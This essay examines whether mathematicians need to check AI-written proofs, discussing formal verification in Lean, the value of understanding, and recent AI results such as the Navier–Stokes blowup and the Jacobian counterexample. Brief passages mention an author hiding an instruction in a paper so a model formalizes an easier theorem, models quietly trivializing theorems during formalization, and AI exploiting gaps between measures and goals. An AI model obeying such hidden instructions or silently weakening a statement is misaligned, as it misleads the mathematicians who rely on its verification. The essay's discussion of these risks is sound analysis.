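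But the premise shows only that human checkers will miss errors. That is a point about reliability, and Tanswell and Berg have argued that reliability is not what makes a justification mathematical. Someone who follows every step of a ten-page proof has the same reasons to believe the theorem whether a person or a model wrote it. If the risk of missing an error removed those reasons, it would also remove them for long human proofs. Tanswell and Berg note that the mathematicians who worked on the classification expect its proof to contain many errors, which they believe are fixable.

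In their view, computer verification does not solve the problem either, because a language model has to translate the informal proof first. If the proof assistant rejects the translation, the error may be in the translation rather than the proof. If it accepts the translation, the model may have turned the theorem into something trivial or added an assumption. An author could also hide an instruction in a paper that makes the model formalize an easier theorem. Somebody would have to check the translation, and that person would again be a reverse centaur.

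Once people have audited the formal statement and the axioms, a formal proof that the checker accepts leaves the theorem in no doubt, even if it translates the written proof unfaithfully. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making almost the same point about formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated. Acceptance may not show that the written argument is correct, however, as Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a rejection proves little.

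They could still say that a machine-checked proof is no better than the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, but by their own account mathematicians have largely accepted that proof. The argument succeeds against an AI system that announces theorems without giving proofs, and it gives good reason to expect human readers to miss errors in long informal proofs. It does not show that a kernel-checked proof with an audited statement fails to meet the standard mathematicians already apply.

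### Lean as an authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a stricter view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Under the methodological scepticism Friedman takes from Descartes, mathematicians do not know that OpenAI's results are true until they have studied them and convinced themselves.

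Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts. Friedman takes one example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to imagine a third crossing soon becomes convinced that it is impossible.

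Mathematicians would know very little if they knew only what they had checked. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, writes that researchers build on a literature they assume and hope is correct, or at least correctable. Easwaran gives the example of an analyst who learns that a side question is equivalent to an axiom that set theorists have shown cannot be proved from the standard ones. The analyst drops the question without first studying the set theory.

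*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends this kind of reliance in general, arguing that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that somebody else does. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes an account of how such trust can amount to knowledge.

Accepting a Lean result relies partly on authority, since most people have to take someone else's word that a very large proof compiled. But people can repeat that check without knowing the subject, whereas nobody can rerun a referee's judgement. Accepting a Lean proof therefore requires less trust in particular people than accepting a journal's approval does.

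Friedman's scepticism is more convincing as advice about how to learn mathematics. Friedman recalls teachers who challenged claims they probably did not doubt. Their questions would have been just as useful to a student who never made a mistake, which is a reason to study proofs for the sake of understanding.

### Who would have to check?

If everyone who used a theorem had to check its proof, a mathematician who cited 30 results in a paper would spend 30 weeks reading proofs, assuming each took 40 hours. The more reliable the results, the fewer errors the checking would find.

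DeMillo and Lipton ask for less. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only through the community's reading and criticism, so some experts have to do that work for everyone else. This is a sensible demand for informal AI proofs at present error rates, especially when many people will use the theorem. If AI becomes very reliable, the demand is hard to defend as a condition for knowing that a theorem is true. It would also permanently rule out the 200-terabyte proof, because no expert can read it. If a kernel has checked a proof, the experts' essential task is to audit the theorem's statement.

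Easwaran requires only that the argument be public, so that a competent person could check any part of it. This requirement remains useful however reliable AI becomes, because if standards of rigour change, or someone finds a bug in a checker, mathematicians can go back to the proof instead of trusting whoever produced it. Meeting it also takes much less work than reading every proof, since an AI company can simply publish its proofs along with its results. An oracle cannot meet it, however good its record, because it gives no proof. Mathematicians could still use the oracle's answers to decide which theorems to try to prove, as they already use probabilistic tests to find numbers worth proving prime.

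However, a public proof is of little use as a safeguard if nobody has the expertise to read it or the hardware to run it, and expertise would probably decline if mathematicians stopped reading proofs altogether. Some people therefore have to keep reading some proofs, but they do not have to read every proof before anybody can know that its theorem is true.

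## Understanding as a reason to read proofs

Even a mathematician who can safely rely on a theorem without reading its proof may want to read it, to find out why the theorem is true. This suggests an argument for human checking that does not depend on errors. It has four premises:

1. Mathematics aims at understanding as well as truth.
2. Checking proofs produces understanding.
3. No cheaper route produces as much.
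4. Without checking, that understanding would be lost.

The first premise is a claim about what mathematics is for, and someone who rejects it will set b, the benefit of reading a sound proof, close to zero in the formula pdL + b − c. The other three premises concern how large b is and whether people could get the same benefit with less effort. Both depend on how people learn.

### What it means to understand a proof

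A reader who understands a proof can, to varying degrees, explain why its theorem holds and use the argument elsewhere. Explaining why the theorem holds includes showing where the proof uses each assumption and what goes wrong without it. Using the argument elsewhere means adapting it to a problem the author never considered, or explaining why it won't work there.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) gives a simple example. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and anyone can verify this by adding them. But suppose you write the numbers in a row and write them backwards in a second row underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together come to 10,100, and one row is half of that.

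A person who has heard the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 from a reliable source knows it. A person who has checked all 99 additions has also followed every step, but would have to start again to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Someone who has seen that the numbers form pairs with equal sums (1 + 100, 2 + 99, and so on) can immediately write down the larger total as 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, or 500,500. They can also see that pairing works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where the numbers are evenly spaced, but not for the squares 1, 4, 9, ..., 100, because 1 + 100 is 101 and 4 + 81 is only 85.

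The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris (2024), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, propose that people understand a proof when they can rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. The plan gives each step a purpose. In the example, we write the numbers backwards to make all the columns equal. On this account, a student can check every line of a proof and still feel lost because they don't see what the steps are for.

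A reader can know the plan of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. Many people know how Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem was organised but could not say why four colours are enough.

### Thurston's answer and Rav's oracle

The 1982 Fields medallist William Thurston thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from a desire for understanding and had little to do with doubts about the proof, as he wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In a passage that Tao quotes, he measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". He later went further in a reply to a student, which Bessis reprints in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He wrote that the importance of even Fermat's Last Theorem lay in the ideas people had developed while trying to prove it.

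Thurston was partly drawing on his own experience. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians then began to leave the subject. He had assumed they wanted answers, but he came to think they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to earn credit for their own theorems.

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, Pythiagora, that instantly and infallibly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav argued that its users would still lack most of mathematics, because the methods and concepts of mathematics are found in proofs. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it have produced techniques used throughout number theory, which Rav thought were far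 more valuable than knowing whether the conjecture is true.

A more recent case supports him. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) recalls spending years on the problem of the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions, which Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. Mathematicians were already confident of the answer, so they would have learned very little from Pythiagora's "true". But Viazovska's 2016 proof contained a method that she, Cohn and three colleagues adapted to 24 dimensions within about a week.

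Rav also predicted that such a machine would be a death blow to mathematics. That seems too pessimistic, because people who value understanding can keep looking for it after they know the answer. DeMillo and Lipton point out that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it. Mathematicians admired the new proof even though nobody doubted the theorem.

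### Can people use what nobody understands?

Cohn also makes a stronger claim, that "understanding and utility are inseparable". People who lack understanding cannot tell what they need to know, so Cohn expects that non-mathematicians will often ask mathematicians the wrong question and that an unexplained answer will seldom be what they need.

Cohn's main example is the abc conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that when positive whole numbers with no common factor satisfy a + b = c, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 5, 3 and 2, and their product is 30, so c is only slightly larger. Shinichi Mochizuki released a purported proof in 2012. Cohn has not studied it, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even so, Cohn argues that it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not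 been able to understand it fully.

This example does not separate understanding from confidence in the result. In 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that Mochizuki's proof had a serious gap, and many mathematicians do not accept that the conjecture has been proved. That doubt alone would stop them from relying on it. If a kernel accepted a formal proof and people audited the statement, mathematicians could use the theorem in their own work immediately, even if the proof were obscure.

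People also use much mathematics they do not understand. Most programmers who choose primes for encryption could not explain why the Miller–Rabin primality test works. Cohn accepts that nobody can understand everything, and applies the claim to the community as a whole. The claim is more plausible on that reading, because somebody had to understand the test to invent it and to see that it suited encryption.

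### Proof as a social process

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, against the movement to prove computer programs correct by machine. They described a proof as a message from which readers take techniques as well as a reason to believe the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, adding that a proof can even be valuable because it is wrong. For example, in 1890 Percy Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem and used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough.

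The social process therefore both establishes that a theorem is true and spreads the ideas in its proof. Formal proofs largely take over the first function, but mathematicians would lose the second if they stopped reading proofs, even if every theorem were certain.

DeMillo and Lipton conclude that the utility of an AI-written manuscript is "effectively zero" if a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking from it. They compare a machine-verified proof to a single bit of information, verified or not verified. But a formal proof also contains every intermediate theorem and shows which results depend on which, so people can search it for ideas, though this may take a lot of work.

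### When solved problems stop measuring progress

Tao explains that mathematicians seldom had to choose between truth and understanding in the past because progress towards one of their goals usually brought progress towards the others. These goals include solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. A hard problem might require a new technique, which attracted researchers, who taught it to students and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of progress towards their other goals.

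Bessis argues that solving a major conjecture used to be strong evidence of new concepts, and that AI has broken this connection. Bessis, for example, became known for proving a classical conjecture about groups of symmetries, but considers the definitions that made the proof possible to be the better work. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. People who rewarded Bessis for the theorem were also unintentionally rewarding the concepts.

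Tao expects the goals to diverge because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. AI companies have a financial incentive to solve famous problems because the results are easy to advertise. Tao adds that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. A kernel closes this gap for correctness because it rejects proofs that only look valid, but no comparable test exists for understanding.

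### The Navier–Stokes blow-up

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a good test of whether a proof can be certain without being illuminating. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid such as water. With suitable units, they say that the fluid's volume does not change and that

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f.

The first two terms are the fluid's acceleration, ∇p comes from differences in pressure, Δu is the effect of viscosity, which smooths the motion, and f is an external force, such as stirring. The problem was whether a smooth motion can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed while its energy stays finite.

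OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, opens with a few pages on the physics and a long outline of the proof, but most readers needed more help to understand it. Avigad and colleagues found the prose mostly incomprehensible, and two weeks after the announcement the American broadcaster NPR ran a story by Brumfiel (2026) titled *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

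The "so far" in the headline was justified. That same month, in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University gave what they call a "readable and accessible version" of the first half of the proof. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduce a simpler model that explains the centre of the flow. A second paper covered the other half. On 27 November, Lei and Ren published a shorter proof of the whole result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026).

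These papers make it possible to outline the mechanism. The fluid forms a thin vortex around an axis. Whenever the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 100, the core of the vortex becomes 10 times narrower and almost 10 times shorter, and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its volume therefore falls almost 1,000-fold while the square of its speed rises about 100-fold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls nearly tenfold. This is how the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

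The vortex alone does not solve the problem, because in a shell around the core it would need an external force that also grows without limit. The proof removes this excess force by adding rapid ripples to the flow. Each ripple averages to zero, but the term (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, and the product of two ripples can have a nonzero average. (The average of cos x is 0, but the average of cos² x is ½.) Two families of ripples, each with the right strength, cancel the excess on average, and further corrections leave only a smooth force. The cancellation works only if the excess points in a suitable direction, so much of the proof goes into designing a vortex that meets this condition.

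Understanding an argument also means being able to use it, and Lei and Ren can. They removed several stages of OpenAI's construction and replaced its endless series of corrections with a finite procedure. They also showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid starts with a suitable motion. They did all this within 12 weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Their simplified proof is still more than 100 pages long, so only specialists will follow it in detail, but OpenAI's manuscript was clearly useful to them, since they credit it with two of their proof's central ideas.

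A few days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had warned on social media that an AI solution might spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He said the answer would have little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can do. Four days later, in the blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding. Research on Navier–Stokes has continued since then, whereas research on foliations dried up. But Navier–Stokes was one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and specialists are unlikely to spend months rewriting more than a few of OpenAI's 722 later manuscripts.

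The case also supports Cohn's point that people need understanding to ask the right question. The official problem allows an external force, but according to Scientific American, many experts had in mind a fluid with no force acting on it. OpenAI's method relies so heavily on the force that it was unclear whether the proof could be extended to the case without one. Someone who knew only that the problem was "solved" could not have seen this limitation.

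Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, settled the unforced case in November with a great deal of help from AI, using a different method. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof shows that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks this result and two others by how well people have digested them. The first, on fluids without viscosity, has a readable proof. The second is the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, which has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a professional write-up. The third, the Riemann hypothesis, existed only as Lean code. All three came with formal proofs, so we can tell very little from a formal proof about how well anyone understands a result.

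### What an answer can do alone

A result can be useful even if nobody understands its proof. Alpöge's result covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Number theorists showed decades ago that if this hypothesis is true, every odd number n that is not prime has a Miller–Rabin witness, a number that reveals n is not prime, below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 300-digit number, this limit is less than a million. A computer can therefore test every candidate below the limit instead of choosing some at random, and if it finds no witness, n is certainly prime. Nobody has to read 17 million lines of Lean to use this test. Other methods could already prove such numbers prime, so the practical gain is small, but many other theorems also assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

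DeMillo and Lipton are unimpressed by this kind of benefit. They say that nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting the "if" clauses once a condition is proved, and that an interesting conditional theorem was just as valid before. The conditional theorem was indeed valid, but anyone who wants to rely on its conclusion needs to know that the condition holds.

Knowing only whether a statement is true or false can also help researchers decide what to work on. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture stops people from spending years trying to prove it. OpenAI began its work on the Navier–Stokes problem partly because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who at that time had solved only an easier problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's agents then unexpectedly solved another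 version of that easier problem, and the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI also gave those agents the solution to the easier problem, including the argument behind the answer, before mathematicians had fully understood it. OpenAI does not say how much the final proof relied on this solution, but the episode weakens one reason for valuing human understanding. If AI systems can reuse arguments that no person has fully understood, human understanding will contribute less to proving new theorems.

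### Understanding and public money

Many mathematicians value understanding for its own sake, but taxpayers may not want to pay for it. Chess players also get great satisfaction from understanding their game, yet few people would say the state should employ thousands of them. Park raises this objection by asking why anyone should maintain "a guild of artisanal mathematicians" at enormous expense if AI systems produce theorems and proof assistants certify them.

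Park replies that certified mathematics can still fail when people apply it, because someone left something out of the model or made a false assumption. A society then needs people who can say what a result does and does not establish. Training them takes ten to fifteen years, so a country has to start before an emergency. This is a good reason to keep a community of mathematicians, but it does not show that they need to read any particular proof.

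Barak gives two further reasons on Windows on Theory. The first is that people will need to be better educated as AI becomes more powerful if they want to stay in control of their future. The second is that pure research has unpredictable uses. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity for many years, but number theory is now the basis of public-key cryptography and GPS depends on relativity. Barak recognises that AI systems could do such research too, but argues that its benefits take so long to appear that nobody could tell in the near future whether an "artificial scholarly community" was producing as much value as a human one.

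The need for control justifies the most spending where mathematics affects other people's lives, as in cryptography or the design of AI systems. It is a weaker reason to pay people to understand a theorem with no foreseeable use. The case for public funding there rests mainly on the chance of later applications and on the value of knowledge that many people can share. Both depend on mathematicians explaining the proofs they read to others.

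## Whether checking produces understanding

The other premises of the argument from understanding are that checking produces understanding, that no easier method produces as much, and that this understanding would otherwise be lost. People have now studied several AI proofs closely enough to test these claims, although nearly all of the proofs concern well-known problems.

### Checking and understanding can come apart

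The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check. It consists of three polynomials of degree up to seven. A reader only has to confirm that the determinant is constant and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calls the verification extremely quick but says the counterexample looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of such a map can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, while the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post mistakenly gives the first number as 1,299, which doesn't affect the argument.) The calculation shows that the conjecture is false, but not why everything cancels.

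People can also understand an argument without checking it, even if the proof is wrong. Anyone who follows a good talk does this, because the speaker explains the plan and the main idea and leaves out most of the steps. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on most inputs unless the problem has some special structure. Two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had not yet studied the proof carefully, but that he found it approachable and clear and recognised all the concepts that a proof seemed to need. The proof turned out to be wrong, and the conjecture stayed open until 2026.

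### Why mathematicians read proofs

For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine research mathematicians about why they read proofs in published work. They identified three strategies: relying on the authority of others who had read the proof, going through it line by line, and breaking it into modules to see how the parts fit together.

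In 2014 they followed this up with an online survey, which 118 mathematicians in leading American departments completed. The respondents said they commonly read published proofs to gain insight, not to check their correctness. They relied on the reputation of the author and the journal, tried out steps on specific examples, and concentrated on the main ideas and methods.

If these answers are accurate, most reading of published proofs is not verification in the sense used here, and mathematicians already get much of their understanding without it. But verification and reading for understanding overlap. A reader who tries a step on an example both tests the step and learns what it does. The studies relied on mathematicians' own accounts of their habits, which may differ from what they do.

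The respondents could read for ideas because other people had already vouched for the proofs. A new AI-written manuscript has no author with a reputation and usually no referee, so its readers also have to worry about correctness. A formal proof would remove most of that worry. On this evidence, machine checking might increase the share of reading time spent on understanding, if mathematicians still have a reason to read the paper.

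### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

The most detailed record of people studying an AI proof concerns two standard problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had worked for decades without lowering either exponent, and many had come to assume that nobody could.

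*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to the paper, an Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the session without any human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two researchers in September, and they published their paper in October.

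The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers). Their product is a huge square matrix, and each entry combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. Earlier fast methods compute the whole product, but the new one computes only the requested entries and saves work because different entries can share intermediate results.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept this core but presented it differently. They avoided the specialised language experts normally use, so that more people could follow it, and left out versions with slightly better exponents because they were much more complicated. They also replaced Claude's own reduction of one of the problems to matrix multiplication with published reductions, which made it clearer how one algorithm could speed up dozens of problems that earlier work had linked together. They then turned the algorithm into a data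 structure that can answer queries not known in advance, and used this to refute special cases of three further conjectures.

The researchers could also explain why the method works. Before Claude's discovery, they had tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude used an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It has few terms, and its intermediate results overlap in a useful way. The researchers do not know whether other identities could be used this way and list that as a question for future work.

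The algorithm's practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, the lower exponent would save about 1% of the steps, and according to the paper, the hidden constant factors are enormous. Its value is therefore almost entirely in what researchers can learn from it. Checking and understanding went together here, because Anthropic had Lean verify the main results only after the paper was finished. Until then, the researchers had to convince themselves that the argument was right, and they took responsibility for it.

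Karingula and Lovett (2026) soon simplified the proof further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accepting weaker exponents in return for a shorter argument based on one rule. Suppose each entry of a product has the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Under their rule, an entry is the sum of six products from a shared collection, minus one product of its own. Each shared product is used in k entries, so computing all the entries takes 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry. With k = 100, that is 1.06 instead of 2. The algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to smaller blocks, following only the entries it needs.

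This simplification was partly automated. The company Agentin AI used a large group of AI agents to explore alternative proofs, while Karingula and Lovett directed the work, judged the suggestions and refined the proof with ChatGPT's help. People still decided what counted as simpler, but the case shows that AI can help people digest proofs as well as find them, and that people who want to understand a result do not have to start from the AI's first proof.

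### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

Formal verification of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came before an explanation, and people learned almost nothing from it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates the check to 20 July, the day the counterexample was announced. Tao published his explanation a day later, drawing on a geometric account that others had already suggested.

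Tao starts with an operation from school algebra, multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) cannot tell which of the three factors was L. The map from (L, Q) to the cubic therefore sends three inputs to one output, as the counterexample does.

The map can still be reversed locally. Suppose L is x − 1, and L and Q change slightly. The cubic's roots move a little, but the one near 1 must still come from L, since the roots of Q are near 2 and 3. Anyone who knows roughly what the factors are can therefore recover them from the product. (L and Q can also be rescaled without changing their product, so Tao adds a condition that fixes the scale and keeps their roots apart.) According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map that can be reversed locally everywhere can also be reversed as a whole, and this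 map seems to show why that is false.

However, the conjecture is about maps from ordinary space to itself, and the allowed pairs (L, Q) form a more complicated four-dimensional shape. Tao shows by calculation that polynomial formulas can turn the right three-dimensional slice of this shape into ordinary three-dimensional space. His account therefore explains more than a thousand cancellations using one fact, but he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why that fact holds.

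A reader of this explanation can do more than one who has only checked the determinant. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds on a related explanation by the mathematician David Speyer, in which the counterexample sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao generalizes this mechanism to every dimension above two and finds maps that send as many points as one likes to the same place. Claude helped with the proofs and the writing, but Gao says the main idea was human. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

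Other attempts were more modest. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) to see how somebody could have found the example without AI. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not why the coefficients are what they are.

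AI systems also used the result. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how a user told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one in four variables with no further human help, and Claude then found one in three variables. Neither system needed people to understand the original counterexample first, though people had worked out the connection between the two conjectures years earlier.

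These episodes count against the premise that understanding would be lost without human checking. Nobody needed to doubt the counterexample to want an explanation, and the formal proof did not stop people from looking for one. The same was true of Lei and Ren's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Obscure theorems, however, may not attract such effort.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a third case. Lean accepted the AI proof of November 2026, and Aaronson wrote that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that human experts had gone through the argument and understood it. Their reading showed that people could follow the proof, which a certificate from Lean cannot show. Still, Aaronson's report is weaker evidence of understanding than a generalization like Gao's, because people can be wrong about how well they understand a proof.

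### When AI explains its own proofs

Asking the AI for an explanation may take much less effort than checking its proof. On the Science Friday radio programme *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt asked why an AI tool that could prove "an awesome theorem" should not also be able to explain it really well. Litt had used ChatGPT to learn about an unfamiliar branch of geometry, and could ask it far more questions than a human expert would have tolerated. The mathematician Emily Riehl thought that an AI's work was unfinished if its proof was incomprehensible. She expected people to look for a better proof themselves.

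Experts have often found AI explanations disappointing. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts solved a problem about how the chance of winning a quantum game falls when players play many copies of it at once. Henry Yuen had worked on this problem as a student, according to Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he wanted to know whether some broader theory would have made the proof's approach obvious, and what else its techniques could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT, but found its mixture of jargon from different fields frustrating and still had "no idea". Idrissi complains, much as the First Proof referees do, that AI exposition spends paragraphs on elementary details and hides the key point in a turn of phrase.

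More polish would not necessarily help. Tao, who warns against proofs that are "too slickly written", argues that the rough places in a human proof show readers where to slow down and also pass on knowledge that authors seldom state outright. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain that Tao had covered in frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught Tao how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out Bourgain's papers.

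This is a good argument against hiding the difficulties, but it does not show that readers need badly written papers. Tao himself distinguishes natural friction from artificial friction, such as typos and poor organisation. An AI system could learn to point out the hard steps, describe the approaches that failed, and leave some of the work to the reader. His example comes from someone who later won a Fields Medal, and many other readers of the same paper may have given up.

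*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, a November 2026 study, measures some of the ways AI proofs differ from human ones. Three models each proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek geometry textbook from about 300 BC. One model did so three times, making five sets of proofs. For each proposition, a model could use only Euclid's definitions and assumptions and earlier propositions. The study then compares what each proof cites with the citations in a standard English translation.

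The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Two AI proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with 0.37 for an AI proof and Euclid's. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to argue from these foundations where Euclid would cite a later theorem to establish the same step.

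This could make AI proofs harder to understand, because a familiar theorem such as Pythagoras' sums up reasoning that the reader doesn't need to repeat. But the study did not test whether readers found the AI proofs harder. Part of the difference may arise because the models had instructions to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves definitions unstated. That cannot explain the whole pattern, because the earlier theorems the models did cite tended to be more distant ones.

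If the problem is partly one of style, software might be able to fix it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof nobody can follow may have an equivalent version that people can, and that an AI could search for it. He proposes length as a rough guide. A proof gets shorter when the writer uses concepts from a shared library or names a recurring pattern instead of writing it out each time. With Karingula and Lovett's rule, for example, the argument became easier to follow once somebody had isolated the repeated part.

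Length is an imperfect measure of how hard a proof is to follow, though, because an unfamiliar idea can make a short proof hard and examples can make a long one easy. In the Euclid study, GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words, compared with 702 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 314 for the human proofs. But it took a genuinely different route from Euclid for 161 propositions, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 34.

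Suppose AI exposition becomes excellent. A 40-hour check of a sound proof might give a mathematician understanding worth 60 hours of later work, a net gain of 20 hours. A good AI explanation might take five hours to read and provide understanding worth 45 hours, a net gain of 40 hours. The check produces more understanding, but most people would do better to read the explanation. After reading it, they would gain at most another 15 hours' worth of understanding from the check.

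In the formula pdL + b − c, b should therefore include only the understanding that people could not get with less effort in another way, which here is 15 hours rather than 60. As AI explanations improve, b may shrink too, even though understanding is as valuable as ever. The value of understanding would then be a reason to read good explanations rather than to check proofs.

Explanations can also be wrong, even when a kernel has verified the theorem. A model could give a plausible reason that has little to do with the proof, and a reader might not notice. The best protection is to test the explanation. If, according to the explanation, the theorem depends on a certain assumption, the reader can drop the assumption and look for a counterexample. If the argument supposedly extends to another case, the reader can try to prove that case and have Lean check the result. This takes work, but it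 tests the reader's understanding more directly than reading the original proof line by line.

### Losing skill and learning from machines

People who stopped checking proofs might gradually lose the ability to understand them. Nobody has measured this among research mathematicians, so the evidence comes from other groups and applies only by analogy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from following an argument. But the study suggests that even experienced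 professionals can lose some skill within months.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The effect on learning depended on whether the students still did the thinking. For a research mathematician, an AI explanation could similarly replace the work of understanding or guide it.

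Go players have faced much stronger machines since 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best professionals. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made over 71 years. The quality of their play had changed little for decades but rose markedly after strong programs appeared, and the players also tried more new moves.

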